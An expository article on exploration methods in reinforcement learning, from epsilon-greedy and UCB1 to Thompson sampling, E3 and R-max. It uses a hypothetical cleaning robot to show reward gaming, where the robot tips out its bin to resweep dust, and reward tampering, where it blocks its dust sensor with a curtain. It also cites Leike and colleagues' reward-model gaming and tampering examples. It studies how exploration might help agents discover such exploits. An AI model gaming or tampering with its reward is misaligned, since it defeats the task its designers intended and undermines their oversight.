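# Optimism, exploration bonuses and the discovery of reward interference in reinforcement learning

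## Exploration, reward and the reward channel

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Over time it shifts towards the actions that have brought it more reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to spend some of its time trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which is acting on what the agent has already learned.

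An agent can explore by sometimes acting at random, or its designers can steer it towards whatever it has tried least. Many steering methods use optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means the agent treats each uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. Others get a similar result with an exploration bonus, an amount that the algorithm adds to the reward or value of an option because the agent has little data on it. Designers use these methods to help an agent learn its task, but the methods might also help it find any untried actions that change the reward itself, for instance by blocking the sensor that measures it.

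### A cleaning robot as a decision process

For example, a cleaning robot might work in a flat with a hall and a kitchen. Dust entering the robot's intake interrupts a beam of light, a sensor converts the interruption into grams, and the grams collected at each step are the reward. The state is a description of the situation at one moment, which here is just the room the robot is in. In either room, the robot's possible actions are sweeping and crossing to the other room. Sweeping the hall collects 1 gram every time. Sweeping the kitchen collects 6 grams half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 3. Crossing earns nothing, and one time in ten the wheels slip on the threshold and the robot stays where it was.

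The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the field's standard model of an environment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. When a task has no end, that sum can grow without limit. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual remedy, which is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

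The value of a state under a policy is the average of this discounted sum from that state onwards. With γ = 0.9, the hall has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if the robot sweeps there for ever. If the robot instead crosses to the kitchen and sweeps there, the hall has a value of about 26.7, even with the idle crossing and the occasional slip. Learning algorithms often keep a value for each state-action pair (one action taken in one state) so that the agent can compare its available actions directly.

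### How a greedy agent gets stuck

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one estimate for every state-action pair. After each step it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over all actions b available in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new experience changes the old estimate. The update moves the entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the action that looks best in s′.

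Suppose every entry begins at zero, α is 0.5, and the robot is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimate. It starts in the hall, where both actions are tied, and happens to sweep. The entry for sweeping the hall rises to 0.5, then 0.975, and climbs towards 10. The entry for crossing stays at zero because the robot never crosses. The robot therefore sweeps the hall for ever, at well under half the value it could have had. Even one trip to the kitchen might not change this. If the robot's first sweep there collects nothing, the kitchen's entries stay at zero, and if it then returns to the hall and collects a gram, it will never leave again.

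Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) point out in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that Q-learning with a greedy policy does not in general converge to the best policy. They also note that greedy learners had produced some impressive systems, including the strongest backgammon program of the time, so greedy learners can get stuck but don't always.

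The convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. No agent does this in a large environment, and Thrun and Moller observe in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments* that many state spaces are too large to explore exhaustively even once. What an agent learns therefore depends on which pairs it visits during training, and its exploration method largely determines those.

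### Random and directed exploration

Epsilon-greedy exploration is the simplest fix. With probability ε the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action that looks best. With m actions, each action other than the best-looking one has probability ε/m. The best-looking one has probability 1 − ε + ε/m, since the random draw can also land on it. If ε is 0.1, the robot in the hall crosses with probability 0.05 at each step, so its first crossing comes after about 20 steps on average.

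A fixed ε keeps the robot making random moves long after they have stopped being useful. Singh and colleagues show that shrinking ε can avoid this. If ε equals c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1, the share of random moves falls towards zero, but the agent still tries every action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. It keeps trying every action because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit.

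Random moves do much worse when a discovery takes several unusual actions in a row. For example, the robot might have five actions and need four particular moves in a row to reach something of interest, with none of those moves looking best at the time. With ε at 0.1, each of those moves has a probability of 0.02, so the chance of making all four is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, a Carnegie Mellon University technical report, distinguished undirected from directed exploration, and surveys still use the distinction. Undirected exploration chooses exploratory actions at random, regardless of what the agent has already tried. Directed exploration chooses what to try next using what the agent has recorded, such as how often or how recently it visited a state, or how badly it predicted what would happen there. R-max, for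 example, treats any state-action pair that the agent has tried too few times as if it led to the highest possible reward. Lecture notes from the Technion, *Efficient Exploration*, class epsilon-greedy as undirected and describe undirected methods as limited to the current state. Epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε of c/n is also undirected, because the visit count affects how often the agent acts at random but not which random action it takes.

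In an early experiment, Thrun and Moller compared random and directed exploration using a simulated robot in a room with one obstacle and two equally good paths to a goal. They restarted the robot whenever it hit something. When it explored purely at random, it crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs and the resulting controller found no path. When it only exploited what it had learned, after a little randomness at the start, it crashed in 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one path. For directed exploration, they trained a second neural network, a "competence map", to predict where the robot's model of the room was inaccurate, and sent the robot there. It crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both paths.

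The crash counts somewhat overstate the benefit of directed exploration, because this version also switched exploration off when it predicted a collision. The room was also tiny. There is other evidence for directed exploration, though. Thrun and Moller cite proofs in Thrun's report that, in various deterministic environments with discrete states, directed rules avoid a learning time that grows exponentially with the number of states. However, Amin and colleagues describe work from 1990 in which simple random exploration was efficient enough as long as there were few states. They also note that a robot exploring randomly may repeatedly take the same unsafe action.

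### Gaming the reward and interfering with it

Formally, the reward is a function that maps a state and an action to a number. Authors differ over where to place it. In the notation of Amin and colleagues, the system returns the reward to the agent, while a diagram in Murphy has the agent compute it internally by comparing its state with a goal. In either case, a working machine needs an actual process, the reward channel, to compute the number and deliver it. In the cleaning robot, this channel consists of the light beam, the sensor, the program that converts the sensor's reading into grams, and the piece of memory that holds the result.

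The robot can collect more reward than its designers intended in two ways. The first is reward gaming, which exploits a badly specified reward function and leaves the reward channel intact. For example, the robot can tip its bin out on the floor and sweep up the same dust again. The beam, sensor and program all work correctly, and the fault is in the reward function, which rewards collecting dust when the designers wanted a clean floor. The second is reward-channel interference (also called reward tampering or wireheading), in which the robot raises the observed reward by acting on the channel instead of doing the task. For example, it can park against a curtain so that the fabric blocks the beam and the sensor registers a steady stream of dust that isn't there.

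Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) also distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, and give an example of each. They study reward models, which are networks that learn from human feedback how much reward to give. For gaming, they reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the reward from the model rose while the actual game score plummeted. Their example of tampering is hypothetical. A player of Super Mario World can execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. In 2018 they considered such examples somewhat contrived, and thought the danger in practice might depend on how carefully engineers followed good software design.

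Leike and colleagues count it as gaming when an agent arranges its surroundings so that a reward model evaluates its observation incorrectly, and as tampering when the agent interferes with the observation itself. A curtain across a beam of light is clearly interference, but some cases may fall between gaming and tampering. Leike and colleagues also list the human feedback, the reward model's code and the machine register that holds the reward as parts an agent might interfere with.

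The distinction still matters because the two problems need different repairs. Rewarding the robot for a clean floor would stop it from tipping out its bin. Changing the formula would not solve the curtain problem as long as the formula depends on the blocked sensor, so the designers would have to protect the sensor. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues presented a formal model of corrupt reward, which separates the reward the agent observes from the reward its designers intended.

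### Why discovery matters

The Q-learning update changes only the entry for the state-action pair that the agent has just tried. Until the robot has parked against the curtain, the entry for parking there keeps its initial value, however large the reward would be. More generally, if an agent starts without prior knowledge, reward can reinforce only behaviour that the agent has already produced. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) makes a related argument about an AI that could seize the button controlling its reward. He argues that if past training has never reinforced thoughts about obtaining reward, the AI will not seize the button for that purpose.

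The proviso about prior knowledge matters. A network used in place of the table will generalise from the pairs it has seen to similar ones it has not, and an agent that has learned from text how light sensors work might work out the curtain's effect by reasoning. A robot with no prior knowledge can only discover that effect by accident, while exploring.

After that first time, the robot can learn to repeat the trick quickly. Suppose the blocked sensor registers 50 grams per step. With α at 0.5 and all the entries for that spot still at zero, a single trial raises the entry for blocking the beam to 25. A second trial, if the robot stays put, raises it to nearly 49, which is more than the 30 that sweeping the kitchen for ever is worth. The robot will now block the beam whenever it is at the curtain, and because the update for each state uses the best estimate in the next one, further visits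 raise the estimates for the moves that lead there. Very little further exploration is needed, because the robot can reinforce the behaviour just by choosing the actions with the highest estimates.

How long the first accident takes therefore matters a good deal. If getting the curtain across the beam requires four particular moves in a row, the epsilon-greedy robot may well wear out before it happens to make them. A directed robot would have a record that it has hardly ever made those moves, which would give it some reason to try them. But it would have the same reason to investigate the bathroom, the doormat and the underside of the sofa, and a large environment contains very many untried things. It is therefore unclear whether steering an agent towards untried actions brings it to the reward channel sooner than random action does.

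## Upper confidence bounds in one-step choices, 1985–2002

Random and directed exploration are easiest to compare in the multi-armed bandit, a problem where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, so each action affects the reward but not which options are available next. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with several arms. An ordinary slot machine is called a "one-armed bandit" because it takes players' money in the long run. They considered clinical trials a worthier example, in which doctors choose among treatments of unknown effectiveness for a long sequence of patients.

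Regret is the reward the agent can expect to lose by comparison with pulling the best arm every time. If the average payoff of arm j falls short of the best arm's by a gap Δⱼ, and the agent pulls arm j Tⱼ(n) times in its first n pulls, then

regret after n pulls = Σ Δⱼ × (expected value of Tⱼ(n))

For example, suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give 0. The gap between their average rewards is 0.2, so each pull of B adds 0.2 to the expected regret. To limit the regret, a designer has to limit how often the agent pulls B, but an agent that never pulls B can't learn that A is better.

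In 1952 Robbins proposed a simple rule for choosing between two arms. The agent pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far, except at preset, increasingly rare times when it must try a particular arm. The average reward per pull then approaches that of the better arm. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes this rule as the prototype for a class of methods in control engineering. But the best schedule for the forced trials depends on the unknown payoffs, so Lai and Robbins looked for a rule that would set it from the data.

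### The least possible regret

Lai and Robbins first proved a limit on how well any such rule can do. In the long run, the agent has to pull each inferior arm j at least about (ln n)/Iⱼ times, so its regret grows at least as fast as

ln n × Σ Δⱼ / Iⱼ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Iⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler number, which measures how much evidence an average pull of arm j gives that its rewards are distributed differently from the best arm's. For arms A and B, I is about 0.081, so B is pulled about 12.3 ln n times, or 114 times in the first 10,000 pulls. The theorem concerns very large n, so 114 is only a guide.

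The limit applies to rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n, whatever the arms' reward distributions. This condition excludes an agent that always pulls A, which has no regret if A is the best arm but a great deal if it isn't.

The proof compares two machines that are identical except that, on the second, B pays slightly more than A. A rule that meets the condition must pull B almost all the time on the second machine, so its chance of neglecting B there must be roughly 1/n. But the agent can only tell the machines apart by pulling B. After m pulls of B, the evidence typically favours the true machine by a factor of about e^(mI). That factor reaches n when m is about (ln n)/I, and an agent that stops any earlier would neglect B too often on the second machine.

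Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that achieves this limit, using upper confidence bounds. An arm's upper confidence bound is a value that its true average is unlikely to exceed, given the data so far. The agent considers the arms in rotation and keeps track of a leader, the arm with the highest estimated average among those it has pulled reasonably often. When arm B's turn comes, the agent pulls B if B's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's estimated average, and otherwise pulls the leader. For normally distributed payoffs with a known standard deviation σ, B's bound after n total pulls, i of them on B, is roughly B's average so far plus σ√(2 ln n / i).

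In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Lai later proved that a class of simple rules based on upper confidence bounds is optimal in the long run, and found in simulations that they also did well over moderate numbers of pulls. But designing such a rule requires knowing which family of distributions the payoffs come from. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) adds that Lai and Robbins's bounds are generally hard to compute, because they depend on the entire sequence of rewards from each arm.

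### Interval estimation

Kaelbling (1994), in *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method for learning agents, interval estimation, that needs only two counts per action: the number of trials n and the number of successes x. With p = x/n as the observed success rate, the agent computes

upper bound = [ p + z²/2n + (z/√n) √( p(1 − p) + z²/4n ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

and takes the action with the highest bound. The designer chooses z, which sets the width of the confidence interval, and z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. An action's bound starts at 1 and can be high for two reasons. The agent may have little data on the action, which makes the interval wide, or it may have good evidence that the action pays well. The same comparison therefore handles both exploration and exploitation. A larger z makes the agent explore more.

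Kaelbling (1996) reports in *Interval-based Techniques* that the method works very well in empirical trials. In an environment with many situations, the designer can run a separate copy for each, but then the agent can't apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

A fixed z can also let the agent give up on the best arm. Suppose z is 1.96 and A, the better arm, gives no reward on its first six pulls, which happens about one time in 250. A's upper bound is then 0.39, below B's true average of 0.4. B's bound will probably settle near 0.4, and A's bound can't change unless the agent pulls A, so the agent may pull B forever. Kaelbling claims that the method converges to the best strategy if the agent keeps trying every action.

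### Deriving UCB1

UCB1, which Auer and colleagues adapted from a 1995 rule by Agrawal, avoids this trap by widening the intervals slowly over time. The agent only needs to know the range of the payoffs, assumed here to be 0 to 1 for simplicity.

The derivation starts from Hoeffding's inequality. If the agent has pulled an arm s times, the probability that the arm's observed average exceeds its true average by c or more is at most e^(−2sc²). The same limit applies to falling short by c or more. To turn this into a confidence bound, one chooses an acceptable probability of error and solves for c. Auer and colleagues choose t^(−4), where t is the total number of pulls so far:

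e^(−2sc²) = t^(−4), so 2sc² = 4 ln t, so c = √(2 ln t / s)

The agent pulls every arm once, and after that always pulls the arm with the largest index:

index of arm j = (average payoff of j so far) + √(2 ln t / nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of times it has pulled arm j. The square root is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls other arms, so every arm eventually gets another try.

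Suppose that after 100 pulls, arm A has an average of 0.6 over 90 pulls and arm B has an average of 0.4 over 10. Since 2 ln 100 is about 9.21, the indices are

A: 0.6 + √(9.21/90) ≈ 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92

B: 0.4 + √(9.21/10) ≈ 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36

UCB1 therefore pulls B, although B has the lower average. B's index is higher than the largest possible payoff because ten pulls are too few for Hoeffding's inequality to give a tighter bound at this level of confidence. If B's average stays at 0.4, the agent pulls B 25 times in a row before A's index is higher again. A greedy agent would pull A. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 would pull B with probability 0.05, whether it had already pulled B ten times or 10,000 times.

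### The regret bound

Auer and colleagues prove that after any number n of pulls, the regret of UCB1 is at most

8 Σ (ln n)/Δⱼ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δⱼ

with both sums running over the inferior arms. To see where the terms come from, consider what has to happen for the agent to pull an inferior arm j. Its index must be at least as high as the best arm's. Either j's bonus is still more than half the gap, or a confidence bound has failed, meaning that j's average is too high or the best arm's average is too low by more than the bonus allows.

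The bonus is no more than half the gap once the agent has pulled arm j at least 8(ln n)/Δⱼ² times. Each of those pulls adds Δⱼ to the expected regret, which gives the term 8(ln n)/Δⱼ. A smaller gap makes this term larger because the agent needs more pulls to tell the arms apart, even though each mistake adds less regret.

The π²/3 comes from failures of the confidence bounds. Each failure has probability at most t^(−4), but by time t the agent might have pulled each of the two arms any number of times up to t. The proof therefore adds the probabilities over up to t² combinations, which gives at most 2t^(−2) at time t. Summed over all t, this comes to π²/3, so failures cause at most about 3.3 extra pulls of each inferior arm on average, however long the agent runs. The remaining 1 comes from rounding up to a whole number of pulls. Cesa-Bianchi's slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, simplify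 the whole bound to (8K/Δ*) ln n + 5K, where K is the number of arms and Δ* is the smallest gap.

For arms A and B, the full bound allows about 1,850 pulls of B in the first 10,000, compared with 114 under Lai and Robbins's limit. In general, the constant multiplying ln n in Auer and colleagues' bound is at least 16 times the best possible. But the guarantee holds after any number of pulls and for any distribution of payoffs between 0 and 1. A more complicated rule in the same paper, UCB2, removes most of the factor of 16.

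### Why optimism corrects itself

When UCB1 pulls an arm with a high index, the arm may really be good, and then the agent loses little or nothing. If it isn't, the new data shrink the bonus and bring the average down towards its true value until another arm has a higher index. Ghavamzadeh, Lazaric and Pirotta, in *Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the principle by saying that there is no regret if the best possible world is the real one, and that the agent learns something useful if it isn't. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, make a similar argument for interval estimation and extend the method to MDPs.

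Pessimistic errors don't correct themselves like this, which is why the greedy cleaning robot never left the hall.

However, the correction works on the reward the agent observes. If one of the arms raised its payoff by interfering with the reward channel, as the curtain did for the robot, pulling it would confirm that it pays well, and UCB1 would settle on it. With ten arms, UCB1 would find that arm within ten pulls, because it starts by pulling every arm once. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 has a 0.01 probability per pull of picking any particular arm that doesn't look best, so it would need about 100 pulls on average, unless its designers also made it try every arm once. Either way the delay is short, because in a bandit the agent can reach every option in a single action.

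### What a shrinking epsilon has to know

The regret of an epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed ε grows in proportion to n, because the agent never stops making random pulls. With ε at 0.1, it pulls B at least 5% of the time, which adds an average of at least 0.01 to its regret per pull. Its regret is at least 100 after 10,000 pulls and at least 10,000 after a million, while the upper limits for UCB1 are about 370 and 550. UCB1's upper limit stays above epsilon-greedy's minimum until about 43,000 pulls, though UCB1's actual regret may be well below its limit.

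The remedy is again to shrink ε. Auer and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically if, after an initial period of purely random pulls, ε at pull n equals

cK/(d²n)

where K is the number of arms, c is a constant greater than about 5, and d is no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. The designer therefore needs to know a lower limit on that gap before the agent has learned anything about the arms. With two arms, c = 6 and d = 0.2, the agent acts entirely at random for its first 300 pulls. If the designer cautiously sets d to 0.02, this rises to 30,000. If d is larger than the true gap, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent may stop exploring before it has identified the best arm. UCB1 doesn't need to know the gap, because its bonuses depend on how often the agent has pulled each arm.

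Random exploration performs very well when the designer knows the gap. Auer and colleagues ran simulations on seven bandits with two or ten arms, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 pulls each. They gave the shrinking-epsilon agent the true gap and the best c they could find for each bandit, and it almost always did best. It did worse on two of the ten-armed bandits because it spreads its random pulls evenly over all the inferior arms, including the very poor ones. Its performance also fell rapidly on most bandits when c was badly chosen.

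A variant of UCB1 that also estimates how much each arm's payoffs vary did about as well as the well-tuned random agent in most cases, without needing to know the gap. It did substantially better than plain UCB1 in nearly all of Auer and colleagues' experiments, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. In one-step choices, then, the main practical advantage of directed exploration was that it needed less tuning.

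### Thompson sampling

The main alternative to upper confidence bounds is much older and comes from Thompson's (1933) *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*. Thompson was interested in how to plan research, and argued that there could be no objection to using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action required before more can be collected".

In Thompson sampling, the agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what each arm's average payoff might be. After every pull, it uses the result to update this distribution, which is then called the posterior. To choose an arm, the agent draws one possible average for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The agent explores without an added bonus because the posterior for a little-known arm is wide, so some draws from it are high. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around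 the true average, and draws far above that average become rare.

If each reward is either 1 or 0, and every average between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the posterior for an arm's average after x successes and y failures is a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and y + 1. In the earlier example, A has 54 successes and 36 failures, while B has 4 and 6. Thompson sampling pulls B when the draw from B's posterior is higher than the draw from A's, which happens with a probability of about 0.11. UCB1 pulls B with certainty.

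That 11% is also the probability, given the prior and the data, that B is the better arm. Amin and colleagues call this approach probability matching, because the agent's chance of taking each action equals the probability it assigns to that action being the best. They class it as directed exploration, even though the choice is random, because the agent's records determine the probabilities.

Thompson sampling and UCB1 both concentrate exploration on arms that might still be the best, and researchers have used this similarity to carry regret bounds over from one to the other. The practical difference is that Thompson sampling depends on the prior. If the prior gives an untried arm almost no chance of a high reward, the agent may not try it for a very long time, whereas UCB1 pulls every arm at the start.

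## E3 and R-max: efficient exploration over many steps, 1990–2003

In an MDP with several states, unlike in a bandit, an untried action may be available only in a distant state, and the agent may have to take unrewarded steps to reach it. A bonus like UCB1's doesn't encourage those steps if it affects only the choice among the actions available in the current state. The methods in this section propagate the value of trying an action back through the value estimates to the states that lead to it.

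### Optimistic initial values and Dyna-Q+

One of the simplest methods is to start every entry in the Q-learning table too high. The cleaning robot can collect at most 6 grams per step by sweeping, so with γ = 0.9 no policy that only cleans can be worth more than 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 60. Suppose every entry starts at 60 and the robot is again greedy, with α = 0.5. If it first sweeps the hall, that entry falls to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 60) = 57.5. The entry for crossing is still 60, so the robot crosses next, whereas it never left the hall when the entries started at zero.

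Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The Many Faces of Optimism*, cite a 2001 proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that Q-learning converges to a near-optimal solution if the initial values are high enough. They add that if the values are much too high, the agent takes a long time to correct them. If the robot's entries started at 6,000, each update would lower an entry by only about 5%, and every entry would need roughly 100 updates to fall to 60.

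Optimistic starting values can make an otherwise infeasible search feasible. Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent with no prior knowledge often needs time exponential in the size of the problem to reach a goal. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in deterministic environments a simple change to the initial values or to the representation of the task removes this problem. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, by the same researchers, describes one such change, which is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every action. If the value estimates start at zero, they are then optimistic, and any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't.

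Optimistic initial values wear off as the agent gathers data, which is a drawback if the environment can change. Sutton's Dyna agents, from 1990, keep a model of the transitions they have experienced and update their value estimates from simulated steps as well as real ones. In the version called Dyna-Q+, the simulated reward for a state-action pair includes a bonus for neglect. The tutorial *Dyna-Q+* gives it as

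simulated reward = recorded reward + κ √(steps since the agent last tried the pair)

where the designer chooses κ. With κ at 0.01, a pair that the agent last tried 10,000 steps ago has a bonus of 1, and after 40,000 steps the bonus is 2. Because the bonus enters the simulated steps, it raises the estimates for the actions that lead to the neglected pair, and the agent will eventually travel there to check it. UCB1's bonus also grows while the agent is doing other things, but only with the logarithm of time. Amin and colleagues describe experiments in which Sutton showed that this kind of exploration is essential in mazes that change, even though it can cost the agent reward in the short run.

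These methods worked, but nobody had proved how long they would take in a general MDP with random transitions. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) note in *R-max* that a 1996 survey discussed optimism under the heading "Ad-Hoc Techniques", and that a standard 1998 textbook called optimistic initial values a "simple trick".

### E3: known states and unknown states

Kearns and Singh presented the first such proof in 1998, for an algorithm they called E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit. The full account, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), shows that the number of actions E3 needs is at most a polynomial in the number of states N and a few other quantities, including T, the number of steps over which the agent plans. With discounting, T is roughly 1/(1 − γ). Without discounting, T is the time a good policy needs before its average reward settles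 near its long-run level, since no learner can be expected to collect a distant reward faster than a policy that already leads to it.

In a state it doesn't yet know well, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. A state counts as known once the agent has taken every action in it m times. If each of N states needs M visits to become known, at least one must be known after N(M − 1) + 1 steps of wandering, because the agent can make at most N(M − 1) visits without visiting some state M times.

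The agent then models only the known states, using the transition probabilities and rewards it has observed in them. In the model, every transition out of the known states leads to a single extra state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the cleaning robot knows the hall but has hardly visited the kitchen. In its model, sweeping the hall earns 1 gram and keeps the robot there, while crossing leads nine times in ten to the extra state, which we can call "elsewhere".

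Whenever the robot is in a known state, it computes two plans from this model:

- For the exploitation plan, elsewhere pays nothing, so the best the robot can do is sweep the hall for an average of 1 gram per step.
- For the exploration plan, elsewhere pays the maximum reward and everything else pays nothing, so the robot should cross. With two tries it gets there with probability 0.99.

The robot follows the exploitation plan if that plan's return is close enough to the best possible in the whole environment. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan, and it resumes balanced wandering as soon as it reaches an unknown state. The robot crosses because the kitchen allows an average of about 3 grams per step.

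### Why one of the two plans must be good

Kearns and Singh prove two lemmas. By the simulation lemma, if every estimated probability and reward in the known states is accurate enough, the return the model predicts for a plan over T steps is within a small error ε of the plan's true return. The required accuracy is proportional to (ε/(NTG))², where G is the largest return possible in T steps, so m grows with the fourth power of NTG/ε.

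The second is the explore-or-exploit lemma. For any margin α, either some plan that uses only the known states comes within α of the best possible return over T steps, or some plan reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability at least α/G.

To see why, suppose the best policy averages 3 grams per step over T steps, no run of T steps can average more than 6, and α is 0.6. If no plan within the known states can average 2.4, the best policy's runs that stay within those states contribute at most 2.4 of the 3 grams, so the runs that leave must contribute at least 0.6. Since no run can average more than 6, at least 10% of runs must leave. A plan that follows the best policy until it leaves the known states therefore has at least a 10% chance of reaching an unknown one.

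Each exploration plan has a reasonable chance of leading to another step of balanced wandering, and after at most N times M such steps every state is known. The agent may stop exploring long before then if the known part of the model already contains a near-optimal plan.

In practice, nobody would tell the agent the best possible return. Kearns and Singh avoid needing it by having the agent compute the exploration plan first and follow that plan whenever its chance of reaching an unknown state is above the lemma's threshold. This version explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything. For the cleaning robot, that would probably include the spot by the curtain, whether or not there was dust there.

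They also suggest a more balanced version, in which the agent follows the exploration plan with a small, shrinking probability. This resembles epsilon-greedy exploration with a shrinking ε, except that the agent commits to a whole plan for reaching an unknown state instead of making a single random move.

### R-max: one plan instead of two

Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, R-max, replaces E3's two plans with one. It keeps track of known and unknown state-action pairs instead of states, and it works as follows in the version by Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*:

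1. The designer sets Rmax, the largest possible reward, and m, the number of trials after which a pair counts as known.
2. The agent assumes that every unknown pair will earn Rmax at every step for ever, which gives the pair a value of Rmax/(1 − γ).
3. For each known pair, the agent uses the average reward and the transition frequencies from its first m trials.
4. The agent computes the best policy in this partly imaginary model and follows it, recording what happens when it tries an unknown pair.
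5. When a pair reaches m trials, the agent marks it as known and plans again.

In symbols, the values the agent computes satisfy

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′) max Q(s′, b), if the pair (s, a) is known

Q(s, a) = Rmax/(1 − γ), if it is unknown

where r̂ is the average observed reward, p̂(s′) is the share of trials that led to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The maximum is the same as in Q-learning.

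Suppose the robot knows both actions in the hall and neither action in the kitchen, with Rmax set to 6. Both kitchen actions then have a value of 60. Crossing from the hall is worth about 53, while sweeping the hall once and then crossing is worth about 49, so the robot crosses. Once the robot knows the kitchen too, sweeping there is worth 30, and the values in the hall fall to about 27 for crossing and 25 for sweeping first, so the robot still crosses. It was exploring the first time and is exploiting now, but the program uses the same calculation for both and has no separate step for choosing between them.

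Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-max for games against an opponent, and treated an MDP as the special case in which the opponent has only one move. They avoided an explicit choice between exploring and exploiting because an opponent may be able to block an agent that has committed to exploring. With R-max, an opponent can keep the agent away from unknown pairs only by keeping it among known ones, where the agent's model is accurate and the agent earns about what it expected.

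R-max has a counterpart to the explore-or-exploit lemma. Over T steps, the agent either comes within α of the best average reward or has a probability of at least α/Rmax of trying an unknown pair. The agent's plan is worth at least as much in the optimistic model as the best plan is in the real environment, because the model never underestimates an unknown pair. The model and the environment differ only at unknown pairs, so if the plan earns much less than the model predicted, the agent must be reaching unknown pairs fairly often, and it gains data each time.

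### Opening a combination lock

A combination lock shows how much the agent can save by planning. The lock has ten steps, with four possible actions at each. The right action moves the agent to the next step, and the other three return it to the start. The agent earns a reward only for the right action at the tenth step. The lock therefore has ten states and 40 state-action pairs. An attempt begins at the start and ends when the agent makes an error or opens the lock.

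An agent that acts uniformly at random succeeds on any one attempt with probability (1/4)¹⁰, so it needs an average of

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts

This takes about 1.4 million actions, since most attempts end within a step or two.

R-max can use m = 1 here, because the lock is deterministic and one trial shows everything about a state-action pair. At first, all four actions at the start look equally promising. If the agent tries a wrong one, it records that the action leads back to the start and gives no reward. When it finds the right one, it records that the action leads to the second step, and it can return there on later attempts. Until the lock opens, some untried pair always looks better than anything the agent knows, so the agent never repeats a wrong pair. Only 30 of the 40 pairs are wrong, and each can end at most one attempt, so the lock opens within 31 attempts and the agent takes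 at most 175 actions in all.

The gap grows quickly as the lock gets longer. With 20 steps, random action needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average, while R-max needs at most 61.

Epsilon-greedy exploration can do even worse than uniformly random action. If every error earns a small reward, a wrong action will look best at each step. With ε at 0.1, the agent then takes the right action with probability 0.025 and needs about 10¹⁶ attempts. Liu and Brunskill (2018) describe the same problem, with greedy actions undoing the agent's progress for a very long time. The lock is an extreme case. Many environments are easier, and Liu and Brunskill also look for conditions under which random exploration is enough. But Langford, in an overview with the same title as Thrun's 1992 report, states a theorem that in some MDPs an agent exploring at random with a fixed probability needs on the order of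 A^S exploratory actions, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states.

The comparison is the same whatever the lock protects. R-max would find the sequence just as quickly if the tenth right action pulled the curtain across the robot's light sensor.

### The polynomial bound

Most environments are less tidy than the lock, and the agent has to try each pair many times to estimate its transition probabilities. The usual measure of how long this takes comes from Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of steps at which its policy is worth less, by more than ε, than the best policy from the state the agent is then in. Strehl and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, the sample complexity of R-max is at most about

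S²A / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁶)

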